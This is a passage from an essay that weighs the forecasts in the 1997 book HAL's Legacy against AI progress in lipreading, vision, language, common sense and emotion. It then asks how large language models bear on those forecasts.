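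Clarke's objection to the scene went beyond the state of technology in 2001. According to Stork, whom Garfinkel interviewed, Clarke thought the image of a speaker didn't contain enough information. Some researchers doubted that even people could understand speech from the face alone. But Wade Robison, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, which had about a thousand profoundly deaf students, remembered one whose deafness he hadn't noticed until they talked alone in his office. When he silently mouthed a question asking whether she could hear him, she replied that she was reading his lips. Robison's story shows that a good lipreader can follow a short, predictable question at close range, which is much less than HAL does.

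Clarke's view that the image could never be enough now seems too strong. Digital Trends reported that LipNet, a neural network from 2016, scored 93% on a standard collection of silent sentences, against 52% for human experts and 79.6% for the best earlier program. But every sentence in that collection follows the same six-word pattern and uses a small vocabulary. As of 2026, programs can also lipread much freer speech when the speaker faces the camera, though they make many more mistakes than programs that work from sound. Stork's view that silent lipreading would remain difficult for decades has held up better than his similar forecast for ordinary speech recognition.

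### Vision

In the sketching scene, HAL asks Bowman to hold a drawing closer and recognises it as Dr Hunter, one of the hibernating crew. Later, HAL points out that Bowman has no space helmet when he is outside the ship in a pod.

The parts of computer vision that worked in 1997 mostly belonged to early vision, in which a program extracts simple features from an image before deciding what it shows. To find an edge, for example, the program compares the brightness of neighbouring points. A row with brightness values of 20, 20, 20, 200, 200 probably has an edge between the third and fourth points. To detect motion, the program compares one frame with the next. Stork's lipreading system used such methods to find the speaker's mouth.

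Azriel Rosenfeld, who wrote the book's chapter on vision, also counted face tracking and emotion recognition among the field's successes. According to Hubbard, he reported that computers could already reliably recognise expressions of surprise, fear, disgust, anger, happiness and sadness. Stork, however, told Wurth that computers "still can't recognize a hand reliably". Both statements can be true, because a face has eyes, a nose and a mouth in a fixed arrangement, while a hand can change shape completely when it closes or turns.

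Takeo Kanade, director of the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, used Bowman's missing helmet to explain the same difficulty to Garfinkel. He said he could probably write a program to detect the helmet if someone told him what it looked like and what colour it was. "We can recognize a particular helmet," he said, "but not 'helmet' in general." Helmets come in many shapes and colours, and what they have in common is largely their purpose, which a program cannot measure from pixels.

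Garfinkel concluded that researchers could build a separate vision system for each task HAL performs in the film, but not one system that could do them all or cope with unfamiliar surroundings. Tomaso Poggio's programs at MIT were good evidence for part of this. One could find a specific person in a group photograph, and another could recognise faces from line drawings, which is close to what HAL does with the sketch of Dr Hunter. But HAL also tells Bowman that his drawing has improved a great deal, and Garfinkel acknowledged that computers of the time could not appreciate art.

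Stork set a higher standard in his overview, which he called scene analysis. He imagined a computer that could look at any view, whether a quiet harbour in the evening or a crowded railway station, and describe it in words. Researchers would have to solve both vision and language and then combine them. He called this a problem of "overwhelming difficulty" and suspected it would be among the last cognitive tasks that computers would do well. Rosenfeld was more hopeful about the visual half, predicting that by 2001 computers would reliably recognise many kinds of objects and actions, as well as gestures and some body postures.

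Rosenfeld was too optimistic by more than a decade. Broad object recognition became practical only after 2012, when researchers began to train large neural networks on huge collections of labelled photographs. Stork was too pessimistic, since by 2023 commercial AI models could describe most everyday photographs in fluent prose, while they still failed at many programming tasks that would take a skilled person a few hours. In 2026, general-purpose models routinely produce such descriptions and can recognise helmets they have never seen before, although they still get some details wrong, such as the number of people in a crowd.

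Stork expected computers to describe scenes only long after they could see and use language. Of his forecasts about the senses, events have most clearly overturned this one. He was right that describing a scene needs both vision and language, and so can't come before either, but he had no strong reason to expect a long delay afterwards. Researchers trained models on images paired with written descriptions, and the models learned to connect the two before either problem was completely solved.

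## Language, common sense and emotion, and why they lagged

Stork rated computers far below HAL in language and common sense in both 1997 and 2001. He also thought that speech recognition and scene analysis depended on these two abilities, so the reasons language and common sense lagged would explain much of the gap between HAL and real machines. He included emotion in neither of his lists and left open whether a machine needs it.

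### Language

Roger Schank, who wrote the chapter on language, directed an institute at Northwestern University that built training systems for companies. Garfinkel described these systems as large databanks of stories from dozens or hundreds of people in an organisation. When an employee asks a question, the program finds a suitable story and plays it back. Schank believed people do something similar when a question reminds them of a story and they use it to decide what to do.

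Stork's overview applied the idea to HAL, whose programmers could record many stories and have it play one whenever it heard the right trigger question. This would reproduce some of HAL's conversation and might persuade a casual listener that HAL understood language. But HAL would have no story for a question that nobody had anticipated. Garfinkel compared using Schank's systems to talking to a videodisc player, and doubted that HAL's programmers had stored instructions for killing the crew.

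One of Schank's earlier programs was more flexible. In the late 1970s he and his students at Yale built CYRUS, which read news reports about Cyrus Vance, the American secretary of state, and stored facts from them. When someone asked whether Vance's wife had met a certain prime minister's wife, CYRUS answered that they had met at a party in Israel. It could answer questions for which it had no recorded reply, but only if they were about Vance.

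ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s, imitated a psychotherapist who turns patients' remarks into questions. It stored no facts about anyone. It looked for a keyword, swapped the pronouns and fitted the rest of the sentence into a template. If a user typed "I am worried about my brother", a template could turn it into "Why are you worried about your brother?" The program would respond just as smoothly to "I am worried because my dead brother phoned me", because it had no knowledge that dead people can't make phone calls.

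According to Stork, ELIZA convinced naive users in short conversations that they were talking to a real person. He thought this revealed more about the novelty of talking to computers, and about "the gullibility of users", than about machine intelligence. ELIZA plays a therapist, who can seem to be listening just by asking "why", so the user supplies all the meaning. But gullibility can't explain all of ELIZA's appeal, since the Los Angeles Times reported that it still attracted hundreds of internet users in 1997, many of whom must have known it was a program. Kurzweil suggested to the newspaper that people were lonely and looking for contact.

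### Common sense

A program that analysed grammar properly would still have trouble with ordinary sentences. In his chapter, Kurzweil described a program that Susumu Kuno built at Harvard in 1963. It found four possible meanings for "Time flies like an arrow", including an instruction to measure the speed of flies and a claim that insects called "time flies" are fond of arrows. Ken Church found a sentence with more than two million grammatical interpretations. People rule out the unintended meanings with the same everyday knowledge that helps them make out speech.

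Doug Lenat set out to give computers this knowledge by having people enter it. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that large programs were brittle, meaning they broke down on problems their builders hadn't foreseen. Their project, Cyc, was meant to provide everyday knowledge that a program could fall back on. One entry might say "Once you are dead, you stay dead", and another might say that sleeping people can't act deliberately. Garfinkel noted that HAL would need such facts both to look after the crew and to work out how to kill them.

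Lenat demonstrated the benefit with two sentences:

- Fred saw the planes flying over Zurich.
- Fred saw the mountains flying over Zurich.

Both sentences have the same grammar, which allows either Fred or the things he saw to be flying. Cyc had entries about planes and mountains, so it could conclude that the planes were flying in the first sentence and Fred in the second.

The difficulty was the number of facts. Lenat's staff had worked for about 13 years and entered more than two million items, according to Garfinkel, but obvious gaps remained. The Los Angeles Times reported that Cyc had recently concluded that any nonhuman resident of a house is vermin, because it had no information about pets. Lenat hoped to "prime the pump" by entering enough knowledge for Cyc to learn the rest through reading and conversation. In 1983 he expected to reach that point in ten years, and in 1997 he hoped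 to reach it by 2001. Cyc never learned independently in the way he intended.

### Emotion

HAL says "I'm afraid" as Bowman disconnects it. Earlier in the film, Bowman tells a BBC interviewer that HAL acts as if it has genuine emotions, but that nobody can truthfully say whether they are real. Rosalind Picard of MIT, who wrote the chapter on emotion, treated recognising, expressing and having emotions as separate abilities.

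In *Affective Computing*, Picard described how her group trained a program to distinguish eight emotions in one person, using recordings of breathing, pulse, muscle activity and skin conductance made over several weeks. The program was right 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Picard warned that this didn't mean computers could recognise people's emotions with 80% accuracy, because the program only had to choose among eight options. She compared it to an early speech recogniser that could distinguish the spoken numbers from one to eight.

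Expressing an emotion is easier. For years the Macintosh had displayed a smile when it started up, and few people thought the computer was happy. The hard part is choosing the right moment. Picard complained that Microsoft's animated paperclip looked joyful just after annoying people. She seriously doubted that machines would have feelings.

People can respond to expressed emotion even when they don't believe in the feeling behind it. Tim Bickmore built an animated character to encourage people during a month-long exercise programme. Users doubted that it cared about them, but they liked and trusted it more than a version without its social skills. Stork noticed a similar effect in *2001*, where the astronauts are so flat, and HAL so lively, that the audience sympathises with HAL even after it has killed Poole.

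Picard relied on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's studies of patients with frontal lobe damage to argue that emotion matters to intelligence. In an earlier MIT report, also called *Affective Computing*, she wrote that these patients had an impaired ability to feel and spent far too long on decisions that other people make easily. She inferred that emotion cuts short a search that logic alone could continue forever. In his chapter on living with computers, Don Norman also stressed emotion, as part of a broader view of intelligence than that of AI researchers, who were preoccupied with the logical kind.

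One objection is that machines might think without emotion, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Picard answered this with studies of emotion's role in human perception, memory and decision-making, but these show only that people need emotion. Her example of a robot with 61 degrees of freedom is more persuasive. The robot could easily damage itself, so her colleague Cynthia Breazeal was giving it internal warnings to steer it away from harmful movements. A machine may therefore need something that serves the same purpose as fear, though it may not need to feel afraid.

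Stork reported this argument without endorsing it. He wrote conditionally, "if emotions are essential", and asked whether readers would trust an emotional computer with their spreadsheets. In 2026, AI models can recognise anger or grief in most plainly written messages and reply in a suitable tone, but people still dispute whether they feel anything.

### Stork's explanation

Near the end of his overview, Stork asked why nobody had built a HAL. He answered that computers did well in narrow, easily specified domains, whereas language and common sense were "basically limitless in their possibilities and hard to specify". Chess is easy to specify, but nobody can list every sensible reply to "How was your day?" or write a rule that separates the good replies from the bad.

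This combines two different things, the size of a domain and how exactly people can describe it. Size can't be decisive, since computers play chess well despite its enormous number of possible positions. An exact description isn't always enough either, since planning programs had trouble with stacked blocks. Recognising a hand is a narrow task, yet Stork himself said computers couldn't do it reliably.

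Garfinkel gave a slightly different explanation that better fits the example of recognising a hand. People learn chess from explicit instructions, so they can write instructions for a computer, but they recognise hands and understand sentences without knowing how, so they don't know what to tell the machine. On this view, programmers had to understand a task before a computer could do it, and a machine that learned from examples might get around this obstacle.

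### The test from language models

Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learn from trillions of words of text. Given the start of a text, a model estimates how likely each possible next word is. During training, software compares this estimate with the word that came next, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word more likely. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. Nobody has to enter the fact that mountains don't fly. A model that has learned it will predict text about mountains better than one that hasn't.

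By 2019, programs based on this approach could answer about 90% of the questions in a test of ambiguities much like Lenat's. In one question, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the program must say what "it" refers to. Critics objected that a program might get such questions right from word associations alone. Models in 2026 can also explain why Fred must be the one flying over the mountains, and answer follow-up questions about him.

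In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, tested whether programs could pass as human. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4o, a modern model tested without the persona, 21%. GPT-4o understands far more than ELIZA by any practical measure, so Stork was right to distrust this kind of demonstration, which measures how well a program imitates a person and what judges expect a computer to sound like.

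Better evidence comes from tasks where success doesn't depend on fooling anyone. A model can read an unfamiliar contract and find the clause that answers a question, or turn a loosely worded request into a program that runs. Models still make strange mistakes. An old riddle depends on the listener not realising that a surgeon is a boy's mother. Some leading models had learned this riddle so well that, as late as 2025, they answered "his mother" even when the question had been changed to say that the surgeon was the boy's father.

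Garfinkel predicted that "understanding" would take 10 to 30 years, whereas Stork expected it to take many decades. Fluent general conversation arrived about 25 years later, so Garfinkel's forecast was closer.

Stork's explanation works well for programs that people write by hand, but it doesn't set a limit on machines in general. Researchers never managed to specify language, but they could specify a training task, predicting the next word, from which models learned much of language and common sense. A version of Stork's contrast remains, because models are easier to train on tasks where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming. The gap METR found between self-contained tasks and the design of new evaluations fits this pattern.

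### What the contributors thought was missing

The contributors to *HAL's Legacy* disagreed about what AI needed, and language models support parts of several accounts.

Lenat thought the missing ingredient was knowledge. He was right that a machine needs a great deal of it, but wrong that people would have to enter it before the machine could learn by reading. Language models learned from text without that step. In 2016 Lenat still argued, in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, that machine learning would be flawed without some hand-coded knowledge. He pointed out that programs that excel at chess and Go can't hold the long conversations on which people base serious decisions. That was true of those programs, but within seven years language models without a hand-coded store of facts were holding long conversations with millions of people.

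Daniel Dennett agreed with Lenat about how much knowledge HAL would need but not about how to supply it. In his chapter, which MIT Press republished as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), he estimated that coding HAL's knowledge by hand would take hundreds of person-centuries. He thought the only practical alternative was years of learning with a body. He put his hopes in Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT whose builders wanted it to have a childhood, make friends and play with real objects. The project ended in the early 2000s without producing anything like HAL.

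Dennett bet that a machine would, in practice, need a body to learn about the world, but language models learned about it without one. He never claimed that a body was necessary in principle, and he expected that engineers could copy a trained mind as easily as a compact disc. Companies now train a model once and run many copies. One could also argue that the models benefit indirectly from bodies, since people with bodies wrote the text they learned from.

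Marvin Minsky blamed AI researchers for moving too early to practical problems such as chess and speech recognition, and for neglecting the general principles of learning, reasoning and creativity. He feared the field would end up with "a growing collection of dumb experts". Language models are much more general, as one model can translate, write programs and discuss a film. But their developers achieved this by enlarging a general learning method, without first working out how reasoning or creativity works. Minsky may still have been right that something basic is missing, since a leading model trains on trillions of words and a child learns to talk from millions.

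Stephen Wolfram also thought deep principles were missing, but he expected to find them in complex systems, where simple rules produce complicated behaviour. Stork compared this to a stream swirling around a rock, in which every water molecule obeys simple laws. Language models follow a simple rule, predicting the next word, and produce complicated results, so Wolfram was arguably partly right. In his 1997 talk, he doubted that details of the brain would help much in building AI, just as details of bird flight hadn't helped much with the first aeroplanes. Language models use artificial neurons, but their designers didn't need a detailed map of the brain.

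Wolfram's other claim, that the standard computers of 1997 already had enough speed and memory, has not held up well. Training one of the largest models of 2023 took roughly ten trillion trillion calculations. The fastest supercomputer of 1997, at about a trillion calculations a second, would have needed some 300,000 years to do them. Stork made a similar mistake when he told Garfinkel that the hardware for HAL was available and that "organization, software, structure, programming, and learning" were the problem. Someone may yet find a method that needs far less computing, but the one that worked was not feasible on the hardware of 1997.

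Kurzweil suggested copying the brain by scanning a frozen one, or a living one with better MRI machines, and recreating its connections in a computer. He predicted that researchers would map the brain's circuits in the first half of the twenty-first century. Stork objected that even a successful copy would reveal little about how the brain learns or represents information. Developers have since built language models that converse fluently without scanning a brain, but this doesn't test Stork's objection, which was about copies of the brain.

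Stork placed himself close to Dennett and Lenat, though he said he might stress the role of learning somewhat differently, but didn't explain how. He also saw strong arguments for copying people's language and common sense, which he presumed would mean identifying the specific methods people use. Language models learned from what people had written, even though the methods people use remained largely unknown. Stork was right to emphasise learning, but learning turned out to need less understanding of human thought than he expected.

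### Stork's later view

By 2017 Stork gave learning an even larger role. He discussed AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, in an essay for HAL's 25th birthday that his employer, the chip company Rambus, quoted at length. Go has too many possible positions for a massive search, so AlphaGo used neural networks trained on expert games and games against itself. Stork wrote that patterns and structure, unlike massive search, seemed to be "the true foundation of much of human intelligence and advanced artificial intelligence".

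AlphaGo is an imperfect example because it also searched. It looked about 20 moves ahead and used learning to narrow the search, according to Electronic Design's *Defeating Top Go Player, Artificial Intelligence Narrows Learning Gap with Humans*. Go is also as well specified as chess, so AlphaGo's success provided little evidence about open-ended domains. Language models gave Stork's view much stronger support a few years later.

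In the same essay, Stork complained that AI researchers face a perpetually receding goalpost. Whenever they make progress in an area such as speech recognition or planning, people say that it isn't true AI. Stork himself had done much the same in 1997, when he wrote that chess programs and his own lipreading systems "do not lead us toward true AI". But he had also named language and common sense as the abilities still missing, so anyone who now dismisses them because a machine has them is moving the goalpost.

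### Danger and blame

In 1997 Stork asked whether HAL murders Poole and the hibernating crew, who should be punished if it does, and whether it is wrong to disconnect HAL without a trial. He left the answers to Dennett, who argued that moral responsibility requires a mind that can have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires, as HAL appears to. In his 2020 introduction to Dennett's chapter, Stork judged the deliberate misuse of AI for human ends to be its most pressing danger. He thought that for quite some time the relevant guilty mind would be that of a "power-hungry human villain" rather than a conscious machine, though he added, "who knows?"
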